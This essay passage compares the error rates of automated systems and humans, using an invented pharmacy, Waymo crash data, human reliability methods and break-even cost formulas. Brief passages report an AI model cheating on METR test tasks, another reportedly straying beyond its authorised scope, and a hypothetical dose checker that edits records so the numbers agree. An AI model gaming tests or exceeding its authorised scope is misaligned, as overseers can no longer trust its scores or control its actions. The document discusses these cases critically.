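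The same reasoning works when there are some misses. In the invented pharmacy, a new version of the software misses 4 harmful errors in 5,000 orders, an observed rate of 0.0008. The upper bound is the rate at which there would be only a 5% chance of four or fewer misses. That rate is about 0.0018, or about nine misses per 5,000 orders on average, so the managers can't rule out a rate more than twice the one they observed.

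Suppose they want to claim fewer than one miss in 1,000 orders. If the software keeps missing errors at the same rate, they'll need about 70,000 orders, or seven months of the pharmacy's work:

| Orders tested | Misses | Observed rate | One-sided 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0 | 0 | 0.0010 |
| 5,000 | 0 | 0 | 0.0006 |
| 5,000 | 4 | 0.0008 | 0.0018 |
| 20,000 | 16 | 0.0008 | 0.0012 |
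| 70,000 | 56 | 0.0008 | just under 0.0010 |

It takes so long because 0.0008 is close to 0.0010, and telling two similar rates apart requires many cases. A version with no misses would reach the same bound after 3,000 orders.

These calculations assume that each order is a separate trial. If a wrong weight stays in a patient's record, the same mistake can turn up in every later order for that patient, so 5,000 orders for a few hundred people provide less evidence than 5,000 orders for 5,000 people.

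They also hold only if the version was not chosen for its result on the same test. A version whose true rate of missed errors is 0.0018 has a 5% chance of missing four or fewer. If a vendor tests twenty such versions and submits the best, the chance that at least one does that well is about 64%. The pharmacy can protect itself by testing the chosen version again on new orders.

A bound applies only to the version tested. Littlewood and Strigini point out that most models of software reliability assume that repairs work, even though a bad repair can add a new fault and make a program worse by any amount. They think confidence can be regained only by running the repaired program for a long time without a failure caused by the repair.

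### Why testing can't demonstrate very low failure rates

By the earlier ratings, a pharmacy that tolerated one harmful error in 100 refills could tolerate only one in 400,000 chemotherapy orders. By the 3/*n* rule, the pharmacy would need 1.2 million chemotherapy orders in a row without a harmful error to demonstrate that rate. Even if all the pharmacy's 10,000 monthly orders were for chemotherapy, this would take ten years.

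Littlewood and Strigini derived a similar result for programs that run continuously. For someone who starts with no opinion about a program and then sees it run for *t*₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another *t* hours is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

Setting *t* equal to *t*₀ gives one half, so after 1,000 hours without a failure there are even odds that the program will last another 1,000. To get even odds of a billion hours without failure, roughly what civil aviation requires, someone would first have to watch the program run for a billion hours without failure. An engineer who begins with a favourable opinion needs less testing, but the conclusion then rests mostly on that opinion. In one of their examples, an engineer who can test for only 1,000 hours wants even odds of a million hours without failure. To reach that conclusion, the engineer essentially has to believe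 it before the test starts.

Finding and fixing faults improves reliability less and less as testing continues. Littlewood and Strigini give test data from a command and control system, where engineers repeatedly estimated the average time to the next failure. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total running time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. This is probably because faults that cause frequent failures show up early, leaving those that rarely cause failures for later. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

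Other kinds of evidence justify some additional confidence, though less than people hope. If a company's development method has produced ten ultra-reliable systems in ten attempts, someone with no prior opinion should still put the chance that the eleventh will fall short at one in twelve. Two programs written by separate teams tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, so multiplying their error rates greatly underestimates the chance that both will fail. A mathematical proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that description can be wrong. Combining all of these justifies more confidence than any one alone, but in 1993 Littlewood and Strigini concluded that the combined evidence still fell well short of the strictest requirements.

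Eighteen years later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) maintain in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that their basic message still holds, but they reject a common reading of it. Other writers had credited them with a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. They had set no such figure, and they call it absurd to apply one limit to every system, since a nuclear protection system might consist of a few lines of code and air traffic control is vastly larger. They also accept that faster computers make very long simulated tests practical, but doubts remain about whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that marks the answers is right. The pharmacy could generate a billion artificial orders overnight, but whoever wrote the generator might never have thought of a nurse entering a weight in pounds in a box meant for kilograms.

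Some engineers have drawn the opposite lesson from this work. They argue that since nobody can demonstrate such low failure rates, regulators should stop asking for them and certify software if its makers follow good practice. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that IEC 61508, the industrial safety standard with four integrity levels, highly recommends statistical testing for the strictest level but also accepts that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Littlewood and Strigini reply, rightly, I think, that good practice doesn't guarantee a particular failure rate, and that people who approve a system on weak evidence should at least know how weak it is.

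Extremely reliable software exists. American telephone switches reportedly met a requirement of at most three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990, but engineers knew this only because so many copies had been in use. Many tasks don't need such reliability. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of robotic surgery, where a moderately dependable machine might reduce risk because human surgeons make a fair number of errors.

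### Waymo's crashes compared with human drivers'

Driving is a task of this kind. Human drivers crash often enough that a large fleet of driverless cars can collect meaningful evidence within a few years. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has published more of this evidence than any other company.

The peer-reviewed comparison is by Kusano and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*. It covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025, and divides crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections. Waymo has since updated the comparison on its website, using the same methods for confidence intervals. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles, with these results:

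| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

The bottom row is based on few events. Waymo had about 3 serious crashes, compared with about 58 expected at the human rate. The calculation used for the pharmacy gives an upper bound of just under 8, which is still less than a seventh of 58, so luck is unlikely to explain the difference. There is too little data to draw the same conclusion about deaths alone. Even if none of the crashes had been fatal, the 3/*n* rule would give an upper bound of 1.1 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, close to the death rate on American roads as a whole.

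The human crash rate is harder to measure than Waymo's. Waymo must report any contact that causes damage, while people often don't report a crash to the police. So for injury crashes, Waymo corrects the human figure using a federal estimate that 32% go unreported. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74%. Waymo also adjusts for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and leaves out human crashes on freeways. It acknowledges that no perfect comparison exists.

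*Rise of the machines* (Teoh and colleagues, 2026), an independent study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), used a different benchmark and also found a large reduction in crashes. It used the companies' descriptions of crashes to select those that a person would probably have reported to the police. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, only 22% of 736 crashes met this criterion. Waymo's driverless cars were in 64 of the crashes that did, over about 50 million miles. Smart Cities Dive gives the resulting rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers from 2021 to 2024, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower.

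The IIHS figure of 4.06 covers police-reported crashes of every kind, but Waymo's benchmark is almost as high for injury crashes alone. Waymo's corrections for unreported crashes and busier streets presumably explain part of the difference. These corrections may well be justified, but they make the size of the reduction depend on the benchmark as well as on the cars.

Results also differed by city. Collision Repair Mag reports that Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin. The Austin result means almost nothing because the cars had driven only about 555,000 miles there. At the average rate, human drivers would have two or three crashes over that distance, so one crash more or less changes the result by tens of percentage points.

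Injury figures are also harder to interpret because many driverless taxis are empty when they crash, so there is nobody inside to hurt. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) found that 52% of driverless crashes across several companies involved a vehicle with no passenger. Among the more serious crashes, 28% of the driverless ones involved an injury, against 66% of the human ones. When Jang counted only driverless vehicles with passengers, the share rose to 44%, so empty vehicles accounted for about 42% of the gap. Jang compared the severity of crashes, not how often they happen, so this doesn't mean that Waymo's 82% reduction is 42% too large. But anyone using injury figures to judge how well the software drives should allow for empty vehicles.

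Jang also found that driverless vehicles in the more serious rear-end crashes were much less likely than human-driven ones to have hit the car in front. Some of the other data are less reliable than they look. Companies recorded 791 crashes in which only their own vehicle was towed and 159 in which the other one was, probably because fleet operators tow any car whose automation won't restart, whatever the damage.

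A system with a good average record can still fail seriously in unusual conditions. National Law Review's *New Study Finds Waymo Vehicles Crash Far Less Than Human Drivers* lists several such failures for Waymo. Austin's school district recorded 19 instances of Waymo cars passing school buses while federal regulators were looking into reports that the cars didn't stop for flashing lights. In May 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles because they slowed at flooded roads but didn't stop. A flood had swept away one empty car. The company issued another recall in June after at least 13 cars drove into closed freeway construction zones.

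Neither the IIHS comparison nor Waymo's benchmark covers freeways, so the crash rates were no evidence about the last of these failures. Analysts have raised a similar limit, that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Strong evidence shows that Waymo's cars have crashed less than people on the city streets where they operate. A city with heavy snow, or a different company's cars, would need its own measurements.

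### Capability without trustworthiness

This work is needed even for AI models that do very well on hard tests. Such tests usually measure whether a model can do a task, but deciding whether to give it the task depends on how often it succeeds.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, estimates the length of task that a model can complete with a given probability. It measures length by how long the task takes a skilled person, and calls the result the model's time horizon. In December 2025, METR published an estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% reliability but only 27 minutes at 80%. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a shorter horizon at 50% (2 hours 42 minutes) and a slightly longer one at 80% (32 minutes). Which model was better therefore depended on how much failure the user could accept, though the estimates had wide margins of error.

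A pharmacy couldn't accept either level, since 80% reliability means that one task in five fails. METR fits a curve to each model's results, and extending Opus 4.5's curve to 99% reliability gives a task length of about seven seconds for a person. The curve probably isn't accurate that far out, and newer models have much longer horizons. Still, a headline figure in hours is very little help in judging whether to trust a model with a task that has to go right 999 times in 1,000.

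Test scores also can't be read as error rates if the model cheats. METR said in June 2026 that its time-horizon figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were not robust because the model cheated on the test tasks. If examiners count a cheated task as a success, the score partly measures skill at fooling the marking program, but if they count it as a failure, they may underrate what the model could do honestly.

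A model can also do its task well and still do things nobody authorised. Reuters reported in September 2026, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because in internal tests it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Without published rates, outsiders can't judge how often this happened. In the pharmacy, a dose checker that never got a dose wrong would still be untrustworthy if it sometimes edited the patient's record to make the numbers agree. Testers should therefore look at everything the system did during a test, as well as its answers.

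### Assuring the AI or surrounding it with safeguards

One response to these problems is to keep improving and testing the model. Another is to assume it will sometimes fail and build simpler safeguards around it that limit the damage. For example, if a model strays outside its scope, a hospital can give it an account that can't edit records.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, argue for the second approach, drawing on their experience with critical systems such as flight control. Engineers normally gain confidence in critical software by understanding how it works, but nobody yet understands in detail how a large trained model works. That leaves methods that treat the model as a black box, such as random testing and red-teaming, in which people try to make it misbehave. Bloomfield and Rushby say these methods provide very low confidence. They especially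 criticize company safety frameworks that respond to a fault in a model by adjusting the same model, which they compare to a fox guarding a henhouse.

They recommend adding a guard, a separate program that checks the system's behaviour as it runs. This works best when an answer is hard to produce but easy to check. In the pharmacy, a guard could hold any order above the maximum dose for that drug and body size, whatever the AI had concluded. Pharmacists can check the table of maximum doses line by line, and programmers can test the comparison at every limit. The managers can then be much more confident in the guard than they could be in the AI after testing it on 5,000 orders.

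But a guard only stops what its rules cover. In the earlier example of a weight typed in pounds, a guard that calculates the maximum dose from the same record would use the same wrong weight and let the excessive dose through. A rule that holds any order when the patient's weight has changed by more than 10% since the last visit would probably catch the error, but someone has to think of that rule first.

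A guard can be built perfectly and still have the wrong rules, and experience in aviation suggests that choosing the rules is the harder part. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to check that software met its specification and safety requirements. They trace the accidents to the earlier step of deciding what the safety requirements should be, and give the MCAS crashes as an example.

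They also expect that comparing the system's answers with those of a second, independently developed system would improve safety. They doubt that anyone can say by how much, for the same reason that Littlewood and Strigini gave about difficult inputs. Two AI models trained on much the same text may well make the same mistakes.

The pharmacy would have trouble measuring the benefit of any safeguard from its test alone. Suppose a safeguard would have stopped three of the software's four misses. With so few cases, the true share of misses it lets through could plausibly be as high as 75%. The managers would learn far more by planting a few hundred wrong doses of different kinds, provided they include the kinds the software tends to miss.

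The AI itself is still worth improving. No short program can check whether a reply to a worried patient is medically sound, so for tasks like that the model's own reliability matters most. A strict guard, such as a rule that holds every unusual order, also sends most of the difficult work back to the staff. And a company that sells a general-purpose model can't design safeguards for thousands of uses it doesn't know about. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that this makes the traditional approach hard to apply, and suggest that such companies work through some representative uses in detail.

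They seem to me to have the better argument for a critical task with a simple check, since the managers can gain confidence in a guard without waiting for 1.2 million orders. They also argue more broadly that safety belongs to a whole system in its surroundings. The FAA certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, and assesses software only as part of a particular aircraft. Waymo's figures likewise describe complete cars on particular streets, not the software alone. The pharmacy should also test the AI, the guard and the account limits together, and plot that whole arrangement on the chart.

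Adelard also advises looking at the complete system before the AI component. One safeguard it discusses is a human operator who supervises the AI closely enough to recognise its faults as they appear. The managers would also have to measure how often that person catches faults, because an experienced pharmacist's catch rate is no easier to know in advance than a program's.

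## Measuring the people who would otherwise do the task

The invented pharmacy's managers can't tell whether their software's error rate of 0.0008 is good until they know how often their pharmacists let a harmful error through. The two-axis chart doesn't include that figure, and few employers know it for their own staff. They know that a pharmacist passed the exams, holds a licence and has worked for years without a serious complaint. But a complaint arises only if somebody notices an error and traces it back to the pharmacist, so a clean record is weak evidence of a low error rate.

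### Estimating human error from published tables

Nuclear engineers had to account for human error when they calculated the risk of an accident, since an operator who leaves a valve shut can do as much damage as a valve that jams. They developed human reliability analysis, which estimates the probability that a person will get a task wrong. In *Review of human reliability assessment methods*, Bell and Holroyd (2009) examined 35 such methods for the British safety regulator and judged 17 of them potentially useful. Two of the most widely used, THERP and HEART, start with a published error probability for a general kind of action, called the nominal error probability, and adjust it for the person's working conditions.

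THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, comes from a handbook that Swain and Guttmann wrote for the US nuclear regulator in 1983. The analyst splits a task into small actions, looks up a nominal probability of error for each one, and raises it for conditions such as stress. The analyst also allows for dependence, since one error can make the next more likely. The analyst then draws a tree of every sequence of successes and failures, and adds up the probabilities of the sequences that end badly to get the total probability of failure.

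The Energy Institute's *Guidance on quantified human reliability analysis (QHRA)* (2012) includes a teaching example about a propane condenser with a failed tube. An operator must close two propane valves before two water valves, or pressure builds up and the condenser ruptures. The analyst starts with a nominal probability of 0.01 that the operator forgets the right order, then multiplies it by 5 for stress, which gives 0.05. The analysis also includes propane valves that stick open, but those sequences add only about 0.0005. A tube fails about once in three years, so the estimate is one rupture every 60 years.

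The institute deliberately put flaws into this example. The valves have no labels, which makes it easier to close the wrong one, yet the analyst adjusted only for stress. Analysts tend to include the conditions their tables have numbers for and leave out others that may matter more.

HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, is quicker. Its inventor, Jerry Williams, described nine general types of task and 38 conditions that make errors more likely. Aghaei, Mirzaei Aliabadi and colleagues (2021), in *Human reliability analysis in de-energization of power line using HEART*, reproduce the full tables. Each condition has a multiplier *M*, the most it can raise the error probability, and the analyst judges what share *a* of that effect applies, from 0 to 1. With a nominal probability of *P*₀, the estimate is

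*P* = *P*₀ × [(*M*₁ − 1) × *a*₁ + 1] × [(*M*₂ − 1) × *a*₂ + 1] × …

Suppose one of the invented pharmacists is checking the dose of a newly launched drug on a busy afternoon, and the screen doesn't make clear which dose is current. The closest task type is following a procedure with some checking, which has a nominal probability of 0.003. The multipliers below are published, but the shares are invented.

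| Condition | Multiplier | Share that applies | Calculation | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar situation | 17 | 0.1 | 16 × 0.1 + 1 | 2.6 |
| Too little time to find and correct errors | 11 | 0.2 | 10 × 0.2 + 1 | 3.0 |
| Poor or ambiguous feedback from the system | 4 | 0.5 | 3 × 0.5 + 1 | 2.5 |

The estimate is 0.003 × 2.6 × 3.0 × 2.5, or about 0.059, so the check would fail about one time in 17. (A failed check harms a patient only if the order was wrong to begin with.)

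The result depends heavily on the shares, which are a matter of opinion. If another analyst put the time shortage at 0.4 instead of 0.2, the estimate would rise to about 10%. The nominal probability is also uncertain. Its published range of 0.0008 to 0.007 would by itself put the result anywhere between 1.6% and 14%.

The formula can give a probability above 1. In *Estimating the impact of label design*, Aceves-Gonzalez, Caro-Rojas and colleagues (2024) asked eight experienced nurses to rate the conditions for giving an intravenous drug in a simulated neonatal unit. When the medicines had look-alike labels, the estimated probability of an error was 1.33, which users of the method have to treat as certainty. The nurses thought that either of two HEART conditions could describe bad labelling, and using the other one lowered the estimate for the same labels to 0.57. Both figures seem far too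 high for a task that nurses do every day. Redesigned labels lowered the estimate under either condition, though, and such a comparison may be worth more than the figures themselves. The Energy Institute likewise thinks that the main benefit is often a better understanding of the task.

### How accurate the estimates are

The best-known test of these methods is by Kirwan and colleagues (1997). They asked 30 practitioners to estimate the error rates of 30 tasks. The researchers knew the true rates, but the practitioners did not. Ten people used THERP, ten used HEART and ten used a third method called JHEDI. According to Bell and Holroyd, the estimates correlated significantly with the true rates for all three methods, and no method did better than the others, but people using the same method didn't apply it consistently enough.

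Aceves-Gonzalez and colleagues report an average precision of 72% in that test. An estimate counted as precise if it was within a factor of ten of the true value. If a pharmacist's estimated error rate is 0.0010, the true rate could easily be 0.0003 or 0.005, and more than a quarter of estimates would be off by more than a factor of ten. Such estimates are good enough for finding a badly designed task, but not for choosing between a pharmacist at 0.0010 and software at 0.0008.

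A count of real errors, where one exists, is better than an estimate. In another of the Energy Institute's teaching examples, an analyst uses HEART to estimate how often a driver will move a railcar while a loading arm is still inside it. The estimate is once in 100 movements, or 7.5 times a year, with a range from about 2 to 150. The site had recorded two such incidents in five years, so the manager could have checked the record instead of paying for the study.

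### Why one error rate doesn't fit everyone

Even a careful count gives an average over people, hours and types of case, which can hide large differences. In 1994 Elmore and colleagues gave ten radiologists the same 150 mammograms, 27 of them from women with breast cancer. The radiologists recommended an immediate work-up for between 74% and 96% of the women with cancer, and for between 11% and 65% of the women without it. Luck could explain much of the first range, because with only 27 cancers it is the difference between catching 20 and catching 26. Luck can't explain the second range, in which the highest rate was about six times the lowest.

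The same person's reliability also varies during the day. Bell and Williams (2016), in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, reviewed about 25,000 papers to update HEART's multipliers and found only 180 that met their standards. They estimate that errors are about 2.4 times as likely at around 3 a.m., when people are least reliable, as at around 4 p.m., when they are most reliable. Each 24 hours without sleep makes errors about 1.2 times as likely, and distraction can make them up to 4 times as likely. If these figures are right, a pharmacy might gain more by preventing telephone interruptions than by sending a tired pharmacist home. However, Bell and Williams call the time-of-day figure provisional, and the figure for distraction is a maximum.

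Attention can also fade within an hour. During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators on patrol were missing submarines, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth built a test to find out. People sat alone and watched a pointer move around a blank dial, one step each second. Twelve times every half hour, at irregular intervals, it jumped two steps, and they had to press a key. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half hour, 26% in the second, 27% in the third and 28% in the fourth. People who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest continued to perform about as well as they had at the start.

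Checking orders is less monotonous than watching a dial, so a pharmacist's attention may hold up better. But wrong orders are rare, and people are more likely to miss errors when they are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms showing cancer and 50 normal ones to the ordinary work of a screening service over nine months. Fewer than 1% of the women screened there had cancer, and the radiologists missed about 30% of the added cancers. When radiologists read the same mammograms in a test where half showed cancer, they missed about 12%. A test with many errors therefore overstates how well people catch them in daily work. Software that treats each order separately is no more likely to miss an error when errors are rare.

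### Measuring the pharmacists' error rate

The pharmacists in the invented pharmacy let a harmful error through on one order in 1,000, an error rate of 0.0010. The most direct way to measure this rate is to check their work again. The managers would draw a random sample of orders that pharmacists had approved, covering every shift. Two senior pharmacists would review each order separately, without knowing who had approved it. They would have to use the same definition of a harmful error as the software's test, because a stricter one would unfairly make the pharmacists look worse.

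In a sample of 5,000 orders, the pharmacists would miss about five harmful errors on average. The same calculation used for the software puts the upper bound on their miss rate at about 0.0021, compared with 0.0018 for the software. Five misses against four is no evidence that the software is better. At these rates, the software and the pharmacists would each have to check about 120,000 orders, a year of the pharmacy's work, before a difference this large between their rates would be unlikely to arise by chance.

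Planting wrong orders takes fewer cases. Suppose the sample shows that one order in 100 contains a harmful error when it arrives. The managers plant another 400 wrong orders, and the pharmacists miss 40 of them, or 10%. The error rate is then 0.01 × 0.10, which is 0.0010 again. The true miss rate is probably between 7% and 13%, so the error rate could be anywhere from 0.0007 to 0.0013, even if the one-in-100 figure is exact.

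The radiologists' results show why the managers should plant these orders slowly. Adding 50 a month takes eight months and raises the share of wrong orders only from 1% to about 1.5%, so the pharmacists have little reason to become more alert. Someone has to stop every planted order before it reaches a patient. The managers should also get the staff's agreement beforehand and promise that nobody will use the results to discipline them. People who know about a test may still be more careful than usual.

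Planted orders don't reveal errors that the pharmacists introduce, such as changing a correct dose to a wrong one. Only the second check of ordinary orders finds those, so it makes sense to use both methods. The result applies to pharmacists who check orders themselves. If they later check the software's answers instead, or lose practice because the software checks most of the orders, the managers will need new measurements.

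### Choosing whom to compare the system with

Whether a system is "better than humans" depends on which humans. In 2025 Takita and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 83 studies of generative AI models making medical diagnoses. The models did about as well as doctors who weren't experts in the field. Several models scored slightly higher than these doctors, but the differences could have been chance. Experts were more accurate than the models by about 16 percentage points, which was statistically significant. Someone could use the same paper to argue that AI had caught up with doctors or that it was well behind them. The models dated from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones are much stronger, but evaluators still have to choose which doctors to compare them with.

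Nori and colleagues at Microsoft got a more striking result with a newer system in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025). They turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into a test in which the system had to ask questions and order tests before making a diagnosis. The system was right 80% of the time, while 21 practising doctors averaged 20%. But the doctors were generalists working without colleagues, reference books or the internet, on cases that a generalist would normally refer to a specialist. The system loses to the hospitals that treated these patients, because their final diagnoses were the answer key, but that comparison is unfair to the system, since the journal had selected cases that somebody had eventually solved. A fair comparison would need a specialist team working on the same cases with its usual resources, which the study didn't include.

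In the invented pharmacy, the software's rate of 0.0008 can look good or bad in the same way. The table treats all the rates as exact for now. It applies Bell and Williams's factor of 2.4 to a typical pharmacist and uses an invented rate of 0.0005 for the best pharmacist.

| Who would check the order without the software | Error rate | Is the software better? |
|---|---|---|
| The best pharmacist | 0.0005 | No |
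| The pharmacist on shift at 4 p.m. | 0.0006 | No |
| The average pharmacist | 0.0010 | Yes |
| The pharmacist on shift at 3 a.m. | 0.0014 | Yes |
| Nobody | 0.0100 | Yes, by far |

The managers should compare the software with whoever would otherwise do the work. For orders spread over the whole day, that is the average pharmacist. If they only want the software for the night shift, they should compare it with the people who work at night. If refills currently go out unchecked after midnight, they should compare it with no check at all. In that case even mediocre software could prevent a lot of harm, but the managers should first ask whether they could hire someone.

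The best pharmacist can't check 10,000 orders a month, so it would be unreasonable to reject the software just because she is better. But if she has time to check all the chemotherapy orders, she is the right comparison for those. People affected by the decision may also want a stricter standard than the average. Waymo's benchmark, for example, includes crashes by drunk drivers, and a passenger could fairly ask how the cars compare with sober, careful drivers.

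### What people add that an error rate misses

An error rate measures performance only on the task as defined. People who defend human judgement often argue that a good professional may also notice that the task itself is wrong, know things that aren't in the data, or refuse an improper order. There is some evidence on all three, but it's more mixed than either side tends to admit.

A person doing a task may notice that the task itself is wrong, as when a pharmacist checking a chemotherapy dose sees that the dose is correct but the patient shouldn't be having chemotherapy at all. Most of the evidence that people do this comes from individual cases, and at least one experiment is evidence against it. Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to look for lung nodules in scans into which they had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty didn't report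 seeing it, and eye tracking showed that most of those had looked straight at it. Concentrating on a task can make people worse at noticing anything outside it. The experiment doesn't show that software would do better, since a program built to find nodules wouldn't report a gorilla either.

There is better evidence that people use context outside the data. Human Reliability's *AI Agents and Human Performance*, a blog post by the consultant Dominic Furniss, describes intensive care nurses who sometimes gave a drug without a prescription when a patient needed it urgently and no doctor was available. They considered how dangerous the drug was and whether the patient was already receiving it. Software that enforced the hospital's rules would have blocked them. But this is an anecdote about breaking rules, and nobody measured whether the patients did better. The nurses didn't want their managers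 to know about the practice, which suggests that designers can easily miss this sort of knowledge.

Leape and colleagues (1999) measured something similar. A pharmacist joined the doctors' rounds in an intensive care unit, where she could hear why they wanted each drug and suggest changes before they ordered it. Preventable harm from prescribing errors fell by 66%, from 10.4 to 3.5 cases per 1,000 patient-days. Some of that drop probably came from having another expert in the room, so the study can't separate the value of the context from that of an extra check. The invented pharmacy could get a rough idea of how much the context matters by logging every call its pharmacists make to doctors for a month and noting whether the reason for each call was anywhere in the records the software can read.

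Two experiments on whether nurses would refuse improper orders gave nearly opposite results. In 1966 Hofling and colleagues had an unknown "doctor" telephone 22 nurses and tell each to give a patient 20 milligrams of an unfamiliar drug, twice the maximum daily dose on the label. Twenty-one set out to do it before an observer stopped them. When the researchers described the same situation to other nurses, nearly all said they would refuse. Rank and Jacobson repeated the experiment in 1977 with an overdose of Valium, a drug the nurses knew, and let them talk to colleagues. Only 2 of 18 were ready to give it.

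Both samples were small, and hospitals have changed since then. Still, the results suggest that people are more likely to refuse when they know the drug and have someone to consult. A pharmacist working alone at night, with an unfamiliar drug and an impatient doctor on the phone, has neither advantage, so the managers shouldn't count on her to refuse.

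## Calculating where the line between system and human falls

The managers of the invented pharmacy now have a loss for each kind of harmful error, and error rates for the pharmacists and the software. The pharmacists let a harmful error through on one order in 1,000, and the first version of the software does so on one in 500. To decide who should check which orders, the managers also need to know what a check costs. A pharmacist's check costs $4 of her time, and a software check costs $0.10.

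### The break-even loss

Moving 1,000 orders from the pharmacists to the software saves $3,900 and, on average, lets one more harmful error through. The move is worth making if a harmful error costs less than $3,900, which is the break-even loss.

The same reasoning works for any task. Let *p*ₘ and *p*ₕ be the error rates of the machine and the human, *c*ₘ and *c*ₕ their costs per case, and *L* the loss per harmful error. Counting errors, a case costs *c*ₘ + *p*ₘ × *L* on average if the machine handles it, and *c*ₕ + *p*ₕ × *L* if the human does. The machine is the cheaper choice when

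(*p*ₘ − *p*ₕ) × *L* < *c*ₕ − *c*ₘ.

The left side is the extra harm per case from using the machine, and the right side is the saving. If the machine is cheaper to run but makes more errors, the two sides are equal at the break-even loss, (*c*ₕ − *c*ₘ) / (*p*ₘ − *p*ₕ). In the pharmacy this is $3.90 / 0.0010, or $3,900 again. A machine that is cheaper and more accurate is the better choice however large the loss.

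| | Pharmacist | Software, first version |
|---|---|---|
| Routine refill | $4 + 0.0010 × $50 = $4.05 | $0.10 + 0.0020 × $50 = $0.20 |
| Chemotherapy dose | $4 + 0.0010 × $200,000 = $204.00 | $0.10 + 0.0020 × $200,000 = $400.10 |

The software should therefore check the refills, and a pharmacist should check the chemotherapy orders. The price of the check hardly matters for chemotherapy, because harm from missed errors makes up 98% of the pharmacist's total.

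The managers should also compare both options with having no check. One order in 100 arrives with a harmful error, so sending refills out unchecked would cost $0.50 each, about an eighth of what they cost when a pharmacist checks them. The pharmacist's check saves money compared with no check only if an error costs more than about $444. On cost alone, the best choice is no check if an error costs less than $12.50, the software if it costs between $12.50 and $3,900, and a pharmacist if it costs more.

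These results are only as accurate as the costs used to calculate them. The $4 is a saving only if the pharmacist does something useful with the time. False alarms also add to the software's cost. If it flags one order in 20 and each flag takes $4 of a pharmacist's time, the software costs $0.30 per order instead of $0.10, and the break-even loss falls to $3,700.

The error rates matter more, because the formula divides by the small difference between them. The test with planted orders put the pharmacists' rate between 0.0007 and 0.0013, so the break-even loss is between $3,000 and about $5,600. The losses for refills ($50) and chemotherapy ($200,000) are far outside that range, so better measurements wouldn't change either decision, though they might change the decision for a task with a loss of $4,000.

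### The highest error rate the machine may have

Rearranging the inequality gives the highest error rate at which the machine is still worth using:

*p*ₕ + (*c*ₕ − *c*ₘ) / *L*.

The machine may be worse than the human by an amount that depends on the saving, and that allowance shrinks as the loss grows:

| Loss per harmful error | Highest error rate for the software |
|---|---|
| $500 | 0.0088 |
| $3,900 | 0.0020 |
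| $39,000 | 0.0011 |
| $200,000 | 0.00102 |
| $1,000,000 | 0.001004 |

However large the loss, the limit never falls below the pharmacists' rate of 0.0010, so expected cost alone never requires a cheaper machine to perform better than the human. A machine that costs more than the human must perform better, because the saving is negative.

This changes the shape of the line on the two-axis chart. Sifakis's diagonal reaches the most critical tasks only where the machine is fully guaranteed. The calculated line is a curve that climbs more and more steeply until it becomes vertical at the human's error rate. To the right of that point, the machine may do any task, however critical. The position of the whole curve depends on how good the human is, which is the axis missing from the chart. In a pharmacy with worse pharmacists, the same software could take on more critical work.

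The formula only picks the better of two options, and both may be bad. The pharmacists are the right choice over the first version of the software, but their error rate is 400 times the earlier tolerance of one in 400,000 for chemotherapy, so the managers still have good reason to look for something better.

### A new version with an uncertain error rate

The new version of the software has an observed rate of 0.0008 (4 misses in 5,000 orders) but an upper bound of 0.0018. For refills this makes no difference, because even at the upper bound the software costs $0.19 per order, against $4.05 for a pharmacist. For chemotherapy, the choice depends on which figure the managers use:

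| Who checks the chemotherapy order | Error rate | Total cost per order |
|---|---|---|
| New version, observed rate | 0.0008 | $160.10 |
| Pharmacist | 0.0010 | $204.00 |
| New version, upper bound | 0.0018 | $360.10 |

Someone with no prior opinion should adjust the observed rate slightly by adding one to the misses and two to the orders, the same rule that gave one chance in twelve after ten successes out of ten. The expected rate is then 5 in 5,002, or about 0.0010, and the software costs about $200 per order, nearly the same as the pharmacist. But if her rate also came from a sample, with 5 misses in 5,000 orders, the same rule would raise her cost to about $244. Managers who apply the correction only to the machine's figures bias the comparison towards the human.

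The test also covered all kinds of orders, not just chemotherapy. If only 250 of the 5,000 were for chemotherapy and the software missed no errors among them, the upper bound for chemotherapy alone would be 1.2%, no better than having no check. The managers would need a larger chemotherapy test before relying on any of the table's rows for the software.

### Reasons to demand more than parity

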